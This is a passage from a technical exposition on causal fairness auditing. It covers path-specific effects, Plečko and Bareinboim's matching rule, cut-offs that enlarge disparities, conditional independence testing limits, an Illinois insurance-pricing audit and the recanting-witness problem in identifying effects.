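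Estimating race weakens the test. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that misclassification mixes other groups' effects into each estimated coefficient. In the running example, suppose the auditor assigns 10% of people to the wrong group. Adding this imperfect race variable lowers the coefficient on the score only from 1.25 to about 1.13. This 9.4% shift is below Huang and Hooker's threshold, so the test doesn't flag the score.

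The choice of outcome in the regression matters even more. The Federal Trade Commission modelled the cost of claims, which corresponds to Y, while the Colorado draft models the insurer's own approvals and premiums, which correspond to D. If an insurer charges P2, regressing P2 on the score gives a coefficient of 1.25, and adding the group leaves it at 1.25 because P2 depends only on the score. The test would therefore pass a formula whose slope comes from omitted-variable bias, though it would flag P1, which uses the group openly. Real premium formulas are rarely linear, so adding the group would usually shift the coefficient somewhat, but a regression on premiums still can't show whether the weight on an input is too high, because that requires data on actual outcomes.

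### The matching rule

Most path-specific definitions set the influence along forbidden paths to zero and say nothing about the allowed ones. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, fill this gap with a rule for every channel:

- **Forbidden channel:** effect of A on D = 0.
- **Allowed channel:** effect of A on D = effect of A on Y along the same channel.

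The second condition is called causal predictive parity. The real outcome determines how much influence is permitted, so the designer doesn't choose the amount. If the score is allowed and the direct arrow is forbidden, the prediction must have a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 2. P3 passes, but P2 fails because its indirect effect is 2.5, and P5 fails because its indirect effect is 0.

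A linear predictor c + bM + kA has a direct effect of k and an indirect effect of 2b. For each choice of allowed channels, exactly one such predictor with the correct average of 1.5 satisfies the rule:

| Allowed channels | Required direct effect | Required indirect effect | Linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | P5 = 1.5 |
| Direct arrow only | 1 | 0 | 1 + A |
| Score only | 0 | 2 | P3 = 0.5 + M |
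| Both | 1 | 2 | P1 = A + M |

P5 satisfies demographic parity. At the other end of the scale, P1 satisfies predictive parity, Y ⟂ A | D: among people with the same prediction, outcomes have the same distribution in every group. For a continuous predictor, this is also called calibration. A model that learns the true probabilities of the outcome from all the relevant variables, including A, satisfies it automatically.

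No predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity if the groups' outcomes differ. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups, and predictive parity requires outcomes to depend on the group only through the prediction. If both held, outcomes would have the same distribution in both groups too. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that designers needn't choose one criterion over the other, because demographic parity expresses the rule for forbidden channels and predictive parity expresses the rule for allowed ones. A designer who allows some channels and forbids others will therefore end up somewhere between the two.

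They support this by splitting the violation of predictive parity into two terms. Take people in both groups who receive the same prediction from P1 = 3A + U:

1. Moving the members of group 1 to group 0 would lower their performance by 3 points. This term depends only on how the world works.
2. The members of group 1 have a U that is 3 points lower than that of group 0 members with the same prediction. This term depends on the predictor.

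The terms cancel, so people with equal P1 predictions perform equally well on average. People with equal P3 predictions have equal scores, so their values of U differ by only 2 points. The terms are then 3 and −2, so group 1 performs one point better at the same prediction, which is the direct effect that P3 removed.

The impossibility result still holds, and matching the effects doesn't guarantee predictive parity even when every channel is allowed. If a designer adds normal noise with variance 1 to P1, the direct and indirect effects stay at 1 and 2. But if the other noise is also normal, group 1 now performs 1.5 points better among people with the same noisy prediction.

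Plečko and Bareinboim applied the rule to the COMPAS data. The figures below show how much each channel raised the rates for non-white defendants relative to white ones, in percentage points.

| Channel | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Through criminal record and current charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |

In their scenario, a court allows only the differences associated with age and sex. COMPAS then violates the rule on both other channels, the direct one and the one through the criminal record. Even if the court had allowed the direct channel, COMPAS would have failed on it, because race had almost no direct effect on recorded reoffending. If the court had allowed the criminal record, its influence on the prediction would still appear too large, at 7.7 points compared with 5.1 for recorded reoffending.

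They also built new predictors for different sets of allowed channels. Allowing no channels gave the smallest difference between the groups and the largest violation of predictive parity. Allowing the record, age and sex did the reverse, as the theory predicts.

### Matching at every value

Because the rule constrains average effects, a crude predictor can satisfy it. Suppose the noise is normal and an employer predicts about 2.96 for everyone with a score of at least 1 and about 0.04 for everyone else. The direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 2, as required. Yet people scoring just below 1 and just above 1 get predictions almost 3 points apart, while score differences that don't cross 1 have no effect on the prediction.

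*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* closes this loophole by comparing slopes instead of averages. Edström and co-authors designed the method for continuous attributes such as age, and define two conditions:

- **Statistical parity in derivatives**, for a path that is not allowed: multiply the derivatives of each variable on the path with respect to the one before it, ending with the prediction. The product must be zero for all values of the attribute and the noise terms.
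- **Predictive parity in derivatives**, for an allowed path: at each arrow, the slope in the prediction model must equal the slope of the corresponding average in the real process, at every combination of inputs.

If the model uses the mediators as recorded and generates only the prediction, the second condition reduces to the last arrow:

∂D/∂m = ∂E[Y | inputs]/∂m.

P3 satisfies this because both slopes are 1. P2 fails with a slope of 1.25, and the crude predictor fails because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

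The stricter requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose the direct path A → Y is not allowed and M → Y is. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy both conditions if and only if

∂²E[Y | inputs]/∂a∂m = 0.

The effect of the allowed variable M on the average outcome must not depend on the protected attribute A. If A has no direct influence on a predictor, the predictor's slope in M is the same for every value of A. If that slope has to match the slope of the average outcome in M, the latter can't vary with A either. Conversely, if the slope of the average outcome doesn't vary with A, the average outcome is the sum of a part that depends only on M and a part that depends only on A. Fixing A at a constant in the second part produces a fair predictor.

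A small change to the running example violates the condition. Let Y = M + AM + V, so that each point of score adds one point of performance in group 0 and two in group 1. (For a binary attribute, the difference between groups replaces the derivative with respect to A.) A predictor that ignores the group must give each point the same weight in both groups, so it can't match both slopes.

Plečko and Bareinboim's average rule can still be met here, but the weight it requires on the score depends on which group is the baseline. Switching from group 0 to group 1 has an indirect effect on Y of 4, which requires a weight of 2. With group 1 as the baseline, the indirect effect has size 2, which requires a weight of 1. Neither weight satisfies the derivative condition for everyone.

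Edström and colleagues simulated both situations. In a linear model, the attribute had a direct effect of −1 and two correlated, allowed variables had effects of 1 each. When they penalised only the direct use of the attribute, the weights on the allowed variables fell to about 0.5. This is the same error as in P2, but the negative direct effect made the weights too small instead of too large. Also penalising mismatched slopes brought the model closer to satisfying both conditions. When the outcome was the product of all three variables, improving one condition worsened the other, so the researchers had to choose a compromise.

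The result is less discouraging for longer forbidden paths, where A influences the outcome through a mediator. The designer can sometimes replace that mediator with a version free of A's influence and predict from the replacement.

### Cut-offs can enlarge a disparity

Organisations that use scores to make yes-or-no decisions usually apply a cut-off. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that this can greatly enlarge a small difference. In its example, a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. A model trained on these records correctly gives every woman a score of 49% and every man a score of 51%. The company then hires everyone with a score of at least 50%, so it hires all of the men and none of the women.

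To separate the two sources of disparity, write S for the predicted probability and D for the decision, which is 0 or 1. The difference D − S, which they call the margin complement, is the amount by which the cut-off moves a person's score. Since D = S + (D − S), the effect along any channel splits in the same way:

effect on D = effect on S + effect on (D − S).

If S is the most accurate score and there are no hidden confounders, the protected attribute has the same effect on S as on the real outcome Y along each channel. The first term is therefore a gap that already exists in the real outcome, and the cut-off adds the second. In the hiring example, 2 percentage points of the gap already exist, and the company's cut-off adds 98.

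The company gains very little in return. Its cut-off matches the old hiring decisions 51% of the time. A lottery that hired each applicant with a probability equal to their score would match them 50.02% of the time and keep the gap at 2 points.

The effect is usually less extreme. In the running example with normal noise, suppose success means a performance of at least 1.5. About 86% of group 1 and 14% of group 0 succeed, a gap of 71 points. If an employer uses P1 to select everyone with at least an even chance of success, it selects 93% of group 1 and 7% of group 0. The cut-off adds 16 points to the gap, bringing it to 87.

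Cut-offs can also reduce a disparity. If the scores were 60% for one group and 90% for the other, a cut-off of 50% would select everyone.

A regulator who allows a channel must therefore say whether the cut-off may add to the effect along it. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish two levels of permission, named after the legal defence of business necessity. Both require the protected attribute's effect on the score through the channel to equal its effect on the outcome. Under weak business necessity, the cut-off may add nothing to that effect, while under strong business necessity it may add any amount. Along a forbidden channel, the effect on the score and the cut-off's addition must both be zero.

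A test of the decomposition used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and assumed that the half of patients with the highest predicted risk would stay in the most acute unit. The direct channel made Black patients less likely than white patients to keep a place, and the cut-off increased this disadvantage. Differences in diagnoses, test results and confounders such as age made them more likely to keep one, and the cut-off increased that difference too. Comparing only the overall selection rates would have hidden these opposing effects.

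In the COMPAS data, race had less influence through the criminal record on the score than on recorded reoffending, but applying the cut-off to the score then enlarged the racial differences. This may explain why, in the 2023 analysis, race had more influence through the record on the predictions than on the outcome.

### If the outcome itself is unjust

The matching rule uses the recorded outcome as its standard, so it can preserve an injustice in that outcome. Suppose Y in the running example is a supervisor's rating. Each point of score raises a worker's real output by half a point, and the supervisor, who has seen the scores, adds another half-point per point to the rating out of favouritism. The recorded effect through the score is still 2, so the rule still selects P3. But one of those 2 points is favouritism that benefits group 1. An employer who gave the score only half the weight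 would predict real output better but break the rule.

The same concern applies to COMPAS. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret the 5.1-point effect on recorded reoffending as a sign of bias in the real world. If more intensive policing produced part of that effect, a prediction that reproduced the effect would pass the bias on to the courts.

One reply within the framework is that society and the law decide which channels are allowed, so the rule doesn't declare any channel just. If the influence through criminal records is unjust, a court can forbid that channel, as the court did in the paper's scenario, and the channel's effect on the prediction must then be zero.

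This reply works well when the injustice has its own channel. In the rating example, the employer could measure output separately, allow the path from score to output and forbid the path from score to favouritism. Without such a measurement, the real difference in output and the favouritism are part of a single arrow from M to Y, so the employer can only keep both or remove both.

A regulator could reduce the problem by treating the matched value as a maximum instead of an exact requirement. This would stop P2 from exaggerating the effect of the score while letting an employer who distrusts the ratings rely on the score less. Plečko and Bareinboim come close to this reading in *Mind the Gap*. Their formal rule requires equality, but they saw no cause for concern when the criminal record carried less influence to the COMPAS score than to recorded reoffending.

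## Average, subgroup and individual versions of the requirement

A regulator who has decided which channels are allowed, and how much influence they may carry, must also say for whom the forbidden influence has to be zero. Suppose only the direct arrow from A to D is forbidden. The requirement then has three versions, from weakest to strongest:

- **Average:** E[D(1, M(0)) − D(0, M(0))] = 0. Switching A while holding M fixed makes no difference on average across the population.
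- **Subgroup:** E[D(1, m) − D(0, m) | M = m] = 0 for every m. The switch makes no difference on average among people with the same M.
- **Individual:** D(1, m) = D(0, m) for every person, where m is that person's own value of M.

For yes-or-no decisions without hidden common causes, the subgroup version is equivalent to D ⟂ A | M. The individual version then implies the subgroup version, which implies the average version, but the reverse implications don't hold. Predictors P1 to P5 can't illustrate the differences between the three versions, because in each predictor the direct effect of A is the same for everybody.

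### Opposite effects in different subgroups

Suppose a university has two departments of equal size, and equal numbers of men and women apply to each.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Direct effect of being male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 55% | 45% | +10 points |
| Law | 45% | 55% | −10 points |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average direct effect is zero, but D ⟂ A | M fails in both departments. A woman whom the chemistry department rejects because of her sex does not benefit from the law department's preference for women. Here a single path has opposite effects on different people, unlike in P4, where two paths cancelled each other within each person.

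The average also depends on where people apply. If 80% of the women applied to chemistry, the average effect with women as the baseline would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, even though neither department had changed its admission rates.

Similarly, the direct effect at Berkeley was almost zero with women as the baseline. That figure combines a 20-point gap in women's favour in department A with gaps of 3 to 4 points in men's favour in departments C and E. The gaps in C and E are small enough to be chance, but those two departments received over half of the women's applications.

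According to *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, optimising a decision rule under an average constraint generally leaves violations inside subgroups, even if nobody intends them.

### From subgroups to individuals

A protected attribute can affect individual decisions even when rates are equal in every subgroup. In the coin-toss example from Bhadane and colleagues, each department admits 50% of each sex, so the subgroup version holds, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

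An auditor who recorded each toss would find the problem at once. Dividing people into smaller subgroups brings the subgroup version of the requirement closer to the individual one. But no dataset records everything that distinguishes people, and each extra variable leaves fewer people in each subgroup to compare.

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, try to limit how many individuals are affected. They define the probability of individual unfairness as the chance that a person's decision would change if A were switched along the forbidden paths. Data can't reveal this probability, because nobody observes both decisions for the same person. Under suitable assumptions, however, data can reveal how common approval would be in each case. Let α be the share of people approved with A at its baseline value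 everywhere, and β the share approved after the switch. Then

P(decision changes) ≤ 2[β(1 − α) + α(1 − β)].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two decisions would differ if they were statistically independent. The share of people affected is at most twice this probability, whatever the true relationship between the decisions.

Chikahara and colleagues also derive tighter limits on the share affected, which is at least |α − β| and at most min(β, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − β). The table compares these limits with the first bound when α = β, which makes the average effect zero.

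| Approved in both cases (α = β) | Smallest possible share affected | Largest possible share affected | First bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 0% | 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% |

Every row satisfies an average constraint, including the first, where everyone or no one might be affected. But the bound approaches zero only when nearly everybody receives the same decision. If α and β are equal, keeping the bound below 10% requires approving fewer than 3% of people or more than 97%.

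The bound can therefore make a fair rule look unfair. Suppose a bank approves the top-scoring half of its applicants, and the score is an allowed variable. The bank ignores A, so the direct effect is zero for everyone, yet the bound is 100%.

Estimating α and β requires a known causal diagram without hidden common causes, and members of both groups at every combination of the other variables' values. The forbidden paths also must not split off from allowed ones at a shared mediator. The method doesn't need to assume particular equations, unlike Chiappa and Gillam's, which assumes that noise is added to each variable. If there are hidden common causes, Chikahara and colleagues can sometimes replace α and β with upper and lower limits.

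They trained classifiers with a penalty based on the bound and compared them with Nabi and Shpitser's method, which constrains the average effect. In simulated hiring data, where they could compute both decisions for each person, Nabi and Shpitser's method brought the average effect close to zero but left individuals affected. The penalty brought both measures close to zero.

Chikahara and colleagues' method was less accurate than the average-effect method on two real datasets, by a margin they call slight. It classified 75.0% of loan applicants correctly, compared with 78.0%, although the test included only 100 applicants. When predicting whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, it was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 81.2%. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone, the kind of prediction the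 bound favors, would be roughly as accurate as their method.

### Why the subgroup version is hard to verify

The subgroup version can be easier to check because it doesn't require knowing both decisions for one person. If M is one of six departments, an auditor can compare the groups' admission rates within each department. But if M is a score measured to many decimal places, no two people have the same M, so the auditor has nobody to compare directly.

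A statistical test should rarely reject a fair process (a false alarm) and often reject an unfair one. The probability that it rejects an unfair process is its power. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can do both without further assumptions. Suppose M is continuous and a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm under every continuous distribution that satisfies D ⟂ A | M. Then its power is at most 5% against every violation, however large the sample. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of processes at random. The theorem still holds if A and D take only a few values.

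The proof alters the data by an amount too small for the test to notice:

1. Start with a process that discriminates directly by group.
2. Replace the distant decimal places of each person's score with a code for their group.
3. The altered score now reveals the group, so A adds no information about D once the score is known. Conditional independence holds.
4. The altered scores may differ from the originals by less than a billionth of a point. A test that rarely rejects the altered data must therefore rarely reject the original data too.

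The bank that put an applicant's sex in the last digit of a converted salary did much the same thing on a larger scale.

This problem doesn't arise when testing whether A and D are independent overall. An auditor can shuffle the group labels many times and check whether the real labels are more strongly associated with the decisions than the shuffled labels usually are. The same method works within each value of M if the values repeat. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents testing as possible when M is discrete and impossible without assumptions when M is continuous.

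Most tests used in practice meet a weaker requirement than the theorem's. For each fair distribution, their false-alarm rate settles at 5% or below as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no such test can eventually detect every violation, which had been an open question. For any such test, there are violations that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, even in the long run.

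This result is less severe than Shah and Peters's. Sutherland also constructs a test whose long-run power exceeds 5% against every violation and approaches 100% against those above a chosen size. So an auditor can hope to find large violations with enough data, but has no general guarantee about false alarms in the sample they have.

### Assumptions that restore power

To get a test with both a reliable false-alarm rate and useful power, the auditor has to rule out some of the fair distributions in advance. Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, list three usual ways to do this:

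- **A specific model**, such as a linear equation with normal noise.
- **Known group shares at each value of M.** In the running example with normal noise, 50% of people with a score of 1 belong to group 1, as do 88% of people with a score of 2. The auditor can repeatedly redraw everyone's group from these probabilities and check whether the real groups fit the decisions better.
- **Smoothness.** If the group shares or the decisions change only gradually with M, people with similar scores are comparable.

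Hore and colleagues add a fourth, monotonicity, which means that higher values of M never make a favourable decision less likely. This is plausible for credit scores and loans. Their test pairs people so that one has a lower score than the other. For example, a pair might contain someone in group 1 with a score of 2.9 and someone in group 0 with a score of 3. P3 gives them predictions of 3.4 and 3.5, in the expected order. P1 gives them 3.9 and 3, so the person with the lower score gets the higher prediction. The test combines the differences over many pairs and compares the total with the totals from randomly swapping decisions within pairs.

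If monotonicity holds, this test controls the false alarm rate in samples of any size. But if an employer rejects overqualified candidates, the test may indicate a violation even though the employer ignores group membership.

Shah and Peters propose a test in which the auditor uses regressions to predict A from M and D from M, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each person and averages the products. If D ⟂ A | M holds and the regressions are accurate enough, the average should be close to zero.

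This test is practical, but like the average version, it can miss violations that cancel out. In the chemistry and law example, the average product is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 in chemistry and −0.025 in law, so the overall average is zero and the test misses both violations. An auditor can avoid this by choosing additional comparisons in advance, such as running the test on chemistry alone.

In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used test and traced its false alarms largely to errors in estimating how the variables depend on M. They doubt that dependence hidden in distant decimals explains why popular tests fail so often. To detect violations, the test also needs a suitable measure of similarity between values of M, but choosing one for better power tends to produce more false alarms. An auditor should therefore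 worry more about estimation errors than about dependence hidden in distant decimals.

### Measuring the size of a violation

The simplest way to handle a continuous M is to sort people into bins and compare the groups within each bin. This ignores differences between scores in the same bin, so a fair rule can look unfair. In the running example with normal noise, suppose an auditor of P3 uses two bins, scores below 1 and scores of at least 1. P3 satisfies conditional parity exactly, but members of group 1 have higher scores on average within each bin, so their predictions are about 0.76 higher on average. An unfair rule can also look fair, since deducting this difference from the prediction of every member of group 1 would leave no average gap in either bin.

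Narrower bins reduce the error but contain fewer people. With bins half a point wide, the false gap for scores between 1 and 1.5 falls to about 0.04. But in a sample of 1,000, the bin from 3 to 3.5 would contain about 46 people from group 1 and, on average, fewer than one from group 0.

An auditor then has to combine the gaps from different bins or departments. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, average their absolute sizes, so that opposite gaps can't cancel:

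The subgroup version of the requirement compares decision rates between the two protected groups at each value m of the allowed mediator M. Writing A for the protected attribute and D for the decision, the average size of the gap is Σ_m P(M = m) × |P(D = 1 | A = 1, M = m) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, M = m)|. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents a gap favoring one group in one subgroup from canceling a gap favoring the other group elsewhere, so the sum is zero only if the decision rates match at every value of M that occurs with positive probability.

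For chemistry and law the result is 10 points instead of zero. For Berkeley's six departments it is about 6.4 points, of which department A contributes 4.2. But chance differences don't cancel either, so even a fair process will usually get a positive value in a finite sample.

This measure compares approval rates, which isn't enough for decisions such as loan amounts. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to every man with a certain income, but lends $5,000 to half of the women with that income and $15,000 to the other half. The average loan is the same for men and women, but the distributions differ. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) use the Wasserstein distance in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*. It measures the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Here each woman's loan would have to move by $5,000, so the distance is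 $5,000. For yes-or-no decisions, the distance equals the gap in approval rates.

Ghassemi and colleagues compute this distance at each level of M and take a weighted average. The weights can be equal, follow each level's share of the population, or follow the average of its shares in the two groups. For Berkeley, these weights give averages of 5.8, 6.4 and 6.0 points respectively. The choice matters more when a small department has a large gap, because equal weights count its applicants more heavily than population weights do.

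A second measure by Ghassemi and colleagues assigns an infinite penalty to matching people with different values of M. Taken literally, this measure is infinite whenever the groups have different distributions of M, which they do in most cases where conditional parity is needed. The weighted average is therefore more useful for an audit. Both measures require M to be discrete or binned.

### A test for insurance prices

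Huang and Hooker designed their pricing test to show compliance as well as violations. A conventional test assumes a company is fair until the data show otherwise, so a company can pass because the sample is too small. Their test requires the company to show that its price gap is within a tolerance set in advance. The company passes if the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside; otherwise, the result is insufficient information. Halving the distance between the true gap and the limit quadruples the sample needed to reach a pass or fail.

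The Illinois data contained 31,382 quotes from the 34 insurers, covering 923 zip codes, of which 104 had a non-white majority. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Average premiums were 35.5% higher in the zip codes with a non-white majority, while the state's measure of risk was only 11.6% higher. For each insurer, Huang and Hooker regressed the logarithm of the premium on this risk measure and on indicators for Chicago and for a non-white majority.

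To pass, an insurer's gap had to be within 5% of the average premium ($18.51 a year), and the ratio of premiums had to be between 0.80 and 1.25. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in majority-minority zip codes, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 11%. It met the ratio limit but not the dollar limit, so the finding that every insurer failed depends on the stricter dollar limit. The risk data were three to five years older than the premiums, and some of the gap may reflect legitimate factors missing from the regression.

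The regression estimates a single gap for each insurer, so this is another test of the average version. Overcharging low-risk minority areas and undercharging high-risk ones could cancel out. Huang and Hooker recommend repeating a failed test within risk levels and regions, but an insurer whose gaps cancelled would pass, so its test would not be repeated. A regulator who wants the subgroup version should require the breakdown by risk level and region for every insurer.

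### Inspecting the rule

When a computer program makes the decisions, a regulator can avoid many of these problems by inspecting the program. If it uses only allowed inputs, the direct effect is zero for every person, and the regulator needs no statistical test. If it also uses A, the regulator can run it twice on each application, changing only A. This gives both D(0, m) and D(1, m) for the same person, a pair that a record of past decisions never contains. If the program uses random numbers, both runs must use the same ones.

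For this, the regulator needs only permission to submit test applications. Reading the code isn't necessary, but it also covers cases that nobody thought to test. A human committee can't be rerun this way, because its members would remember the first application.

Inspection has to cover how the program's inputs are calculated, or the bank with the doctored salaries would pass. Even then, inspection can't settle every question about longer forbidden paths. If a lender's program uses neighbourhood, and the path from race through neighbourhood is forbidden, the regulator needs to know where each applicant would have lived had their race been different. The program doesn't contain this information, so the regulator has to estimate it from population data.

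## When the forbidden influence can be computed from data

Statisticians call an effect identified if an analyst can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given the causal diagram. Whether the influence along a forbidden path is identified depends largely on whether people or a computer program made the decisions. An auditor can run a program on any input, but a committee's past decisions leave only records, which often omit some of what the committee considered.

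### Auditing a program

Suppose a program computes D = f(A, M), and only the direct arrow from A to D is forbidden. With group 0 as the baseline, the direct effect is E[f(1, M(0)) − f(0, M(0))], where M(0) is the mediator each person would have in group 0. If A and M have no common cause, M(0) has the same distribution as M among the people who are actually in group 0, so

direct effect = Σ_m [f(1, m) − f(0, m)] × P(M = m | A = 0).

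Running the program twice, as described earlier, gives the difference for each person in group 0, and the auditor averages these differences. If the program computes M + AM, each person's difference equals their score, so the differences average 0 over group 0 and 2 over group 1. The auditor should therefore look at the individual differences as well as the average.

Several assumptions that an audit of past decisions needs disappear here:

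- The auditor doesn't have to assume that M and D lack a hidden common cause, because the program responds only to its inputs.
- The auditor doesn't need data on people from both groups at every value of M, because the program also accepts combinations that no real applicant has.
- If the question concerns only people in group 0, A and M may even have a common cause, because these people's recorded M is their M(0).

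For the indirect effect, the auditor also has to use population data to estimate the mediator values that people in group 0 would have had in group 1.

### Auditing past decisions

Without a formula to run, the auditor has to estimate the committee's behaviour from its records. The mediation formula replaces f with recorded averages:

direct effect = Σ_m {E[D | A = 1, M = m] − E[D | A = 0, M = m]} × P(M = m | A = 0).

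The earlier Berkeley calculation, which applied the men's admission rates to the women's choice of departments, used this formula. If the records include background variables C, such as age, the auditor does the calculation separately for each value of C and averages the results.

The formula is correct only under assumptions that Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, state for medical treatments. Besides requiring that the recorded values match the potential outcomes for each person's actual group, they assume:

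- **Overlap.** Both groups occur at every value of C, and they share the relevant values of the mediator.
- **No confounding of A.** Among people with the same C, group membership is independent of the mediators and decisions they would have in either group: {D(a′, m), M(a)} ⟂ A | C.
- **Cross-world independence.** Among people in group a with the same C, the mediator is independent of the decision they would receive in group a′ if their mediator were set to m: D(a′, m) ⟂ M(a) | A = a, C.

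The last two conditions together make up sequential ignorability. When a and a′ differ, cross-world independence relates the mediator value a person would have in one group to the decision that person would receive in the other. Nobody can observe both, so neither records nor experiments that set group and mediator can test this assumption.

The mediation formula can give a wrong answer without anyone noticing. Suppose half of the applicants to a university have a talent for physics and half for history, but nobody records which. Every woman applies to the department that suits her, while men choose at random. The committee decides whether to admit each woman by tossing a coin, and admits a man only if his talent matches the department. Each department then admits half of its men and half of its women, so the mediation formula gives a direct effect of zero. Yet if the committee had treated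 the women as men, it would have admitted all of them, so the true direct effect of being male is 50 percentage points.

A committee that tossed a coin for everyone would produce the same records, and the same results in any experiment that assigned applicants a sex and a department. Talent affects the choice of department only for women and the decision only for men, so no such experiment could show that talent affects both.

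Changing the sex on women's forms after they had applied would show the difference. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids nested counterfactuals, so that future randomised trials can test claims about mediation. But an auditor of past decisions usually can't run such a trial.

Missing inputs are a more common problem. Nabi and Shpitser wanted to audit COMPAS, but its formula is proprietary, and their data lacked some of its inputs, such as family history and social status. They approximated the score from prior convictions, age and gender, and treated prior convictions as an allowed channel. They estimated that a white defendant's odds of a high-risk result would be 2.1 times higher if he were Black. They call this a direct effect, but they also say the tool doesn't use race, so the effect probably comes from the missing inputs or from hidden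 common causes. An audit of the formula itself would find no direct effect, and a court would then have to decide whether family history is an acceptable channel.

### The recanting witness

Some effects are not identified even if the records are complete and nothing is hidden. Suppose race (A) affects educational opportunities (E), which affect academic preparation (M). A college considers both preparation and opportunities, for instance by favouring applicants from well-funded schools. The diagram has four variables and two paths:

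- A → E → M → D, which the regulator allows
- A → E → D, which the regulator forbids

As in the earlier admissions example, isolating one path gives opportunities (E) two values at once, one for the arrow E → D and another for E → M. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call E a recanting witness, because it reflects one value of A along one path and a different value along the other. In general, a recanting witness is a variable that A reaches along a chosen path, and from which both a chosen path and a path that was not chosen lead to the decision. They proved that if there are no hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is identified exactly when there is no recanting witness.

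Their proof uses two models that agree on every possible experiment. We can describe them with three equally common types of applicant, who would have good or poor opportunities depending on their group:

| Applicant type | Model 1, in group 0 | Model 1, in group 1 | Model 2, in group 0 | Model 2, in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | poor | good | good | good |
| II | good | poor | good | poor |
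| III | good | poor | poor | poor |

In both models, two-thirds of people would have good opportunities if they were in group 0, and one-third would if they were in group 1. Preparation is good whenever opportunities are good. The college admits everyone with good opportunities or good preparation, and half of the rest.

We use group 0 as the baseline and switch A along the forbidden path only. In model 1, every applicant has good opportunities in exactly one of the groups, so the college admits them all. In model 2, type III applicants have poor opportunities in both groups and the college admits half of them, so the overall rate is 83%. The baseline rate is 83% in both models, so the forbidden effect is 17 percentage points in model 1 and zero in model 2.

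The auditor already has the college's full formula but doesn't know how each person's opportunities in one group relate to those they would have in the other. Avin and his co-authors note that linear models are an exception. If E = 10 + 4A + U, for example, each person's two values of E differ by exactly 4, which is why the analyst in the earlier admissions example could multiply coefficients along each path.

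An analyst can find out whether there is a recanting witness by checking the arrows that leave A. If each arrow begins only allowed paths or only forbidden ones, the effect is identified. Suppose A affects an allowed mediator M and a forbidden mediator X, neither of which affects the other. The effect along A → X → D is then

Σ_{m,x} E[D | A = 0, M = m, X = x] × P(M = m | A = 0) × P(X = x | A = 1) − E[D | A = 0].

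The rule for labelling paths can therefore determine whether an audit is possible. In the earlier hiring example, the sceptical default forbids the direct path from neighbourhood to the decision and permits the path through exam grades, so neighbourhood is a recanting witness. The benevolent default forbids both paths, and the effect is identified.

Sometimes an analyst can't separate the effects of several paths but can still estimate their total. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers four paths from A to an outcome: a direct arrow, a path through the mediator alone, a path through the witness alone, and a path through the witness and then the mediator. The standard assumptions identify the effects along the direct arrow and through the mediator alone. They also identify the combined effect of the two paths through the witness, but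 not how it divides between them. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists cross-world independence among its assumptions even for the path through the mediator alone.

Hidden common causes can also prevent identification. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, extends the rule from single variables to districts, which are sets of variables linked by hidden common causes. An effect is not identified if one arrow from A into a district begins a forbidden path and another arrow from A into the same district begins an allowed one. In Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis, the unrecorded state of residence links department M and decision D, so they form a district. The forbidden arrow A → D and the allowed arrow A → M both lead into it, so the direct effect is not identified.

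Passing this test isn't enough either. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the total effect of A on the outcome must also be identified, and hidden causes can prevent even that.

### What to do when an effect is not identified

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, estimate path-specific effects in historical data and count anything above 5 percentage points as discrimination. They treat sex as the protected attribute and forbid the direct arrow from sex to the outcome and every path through marital status. In US census data on income, they found a direct effect of 2.5 points in men's favour and an effect of 17.5 points through marital status. In Dutch census data on occupation, the direct effect was 22.0 points and the effect through marital status was 0.1.

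Zhang and his co-authors did not have to deal with a recanting witness in either dataset, but their algorithm can handle one. For each witness, it finds the variables that the witness reaches through a forbidden attribute and deletes their arrows into the decision, so that the forbidden effect can be identified in the altered diagram. They reason that the owner of the data may want to prevent discrimination even when nobody can measure it.

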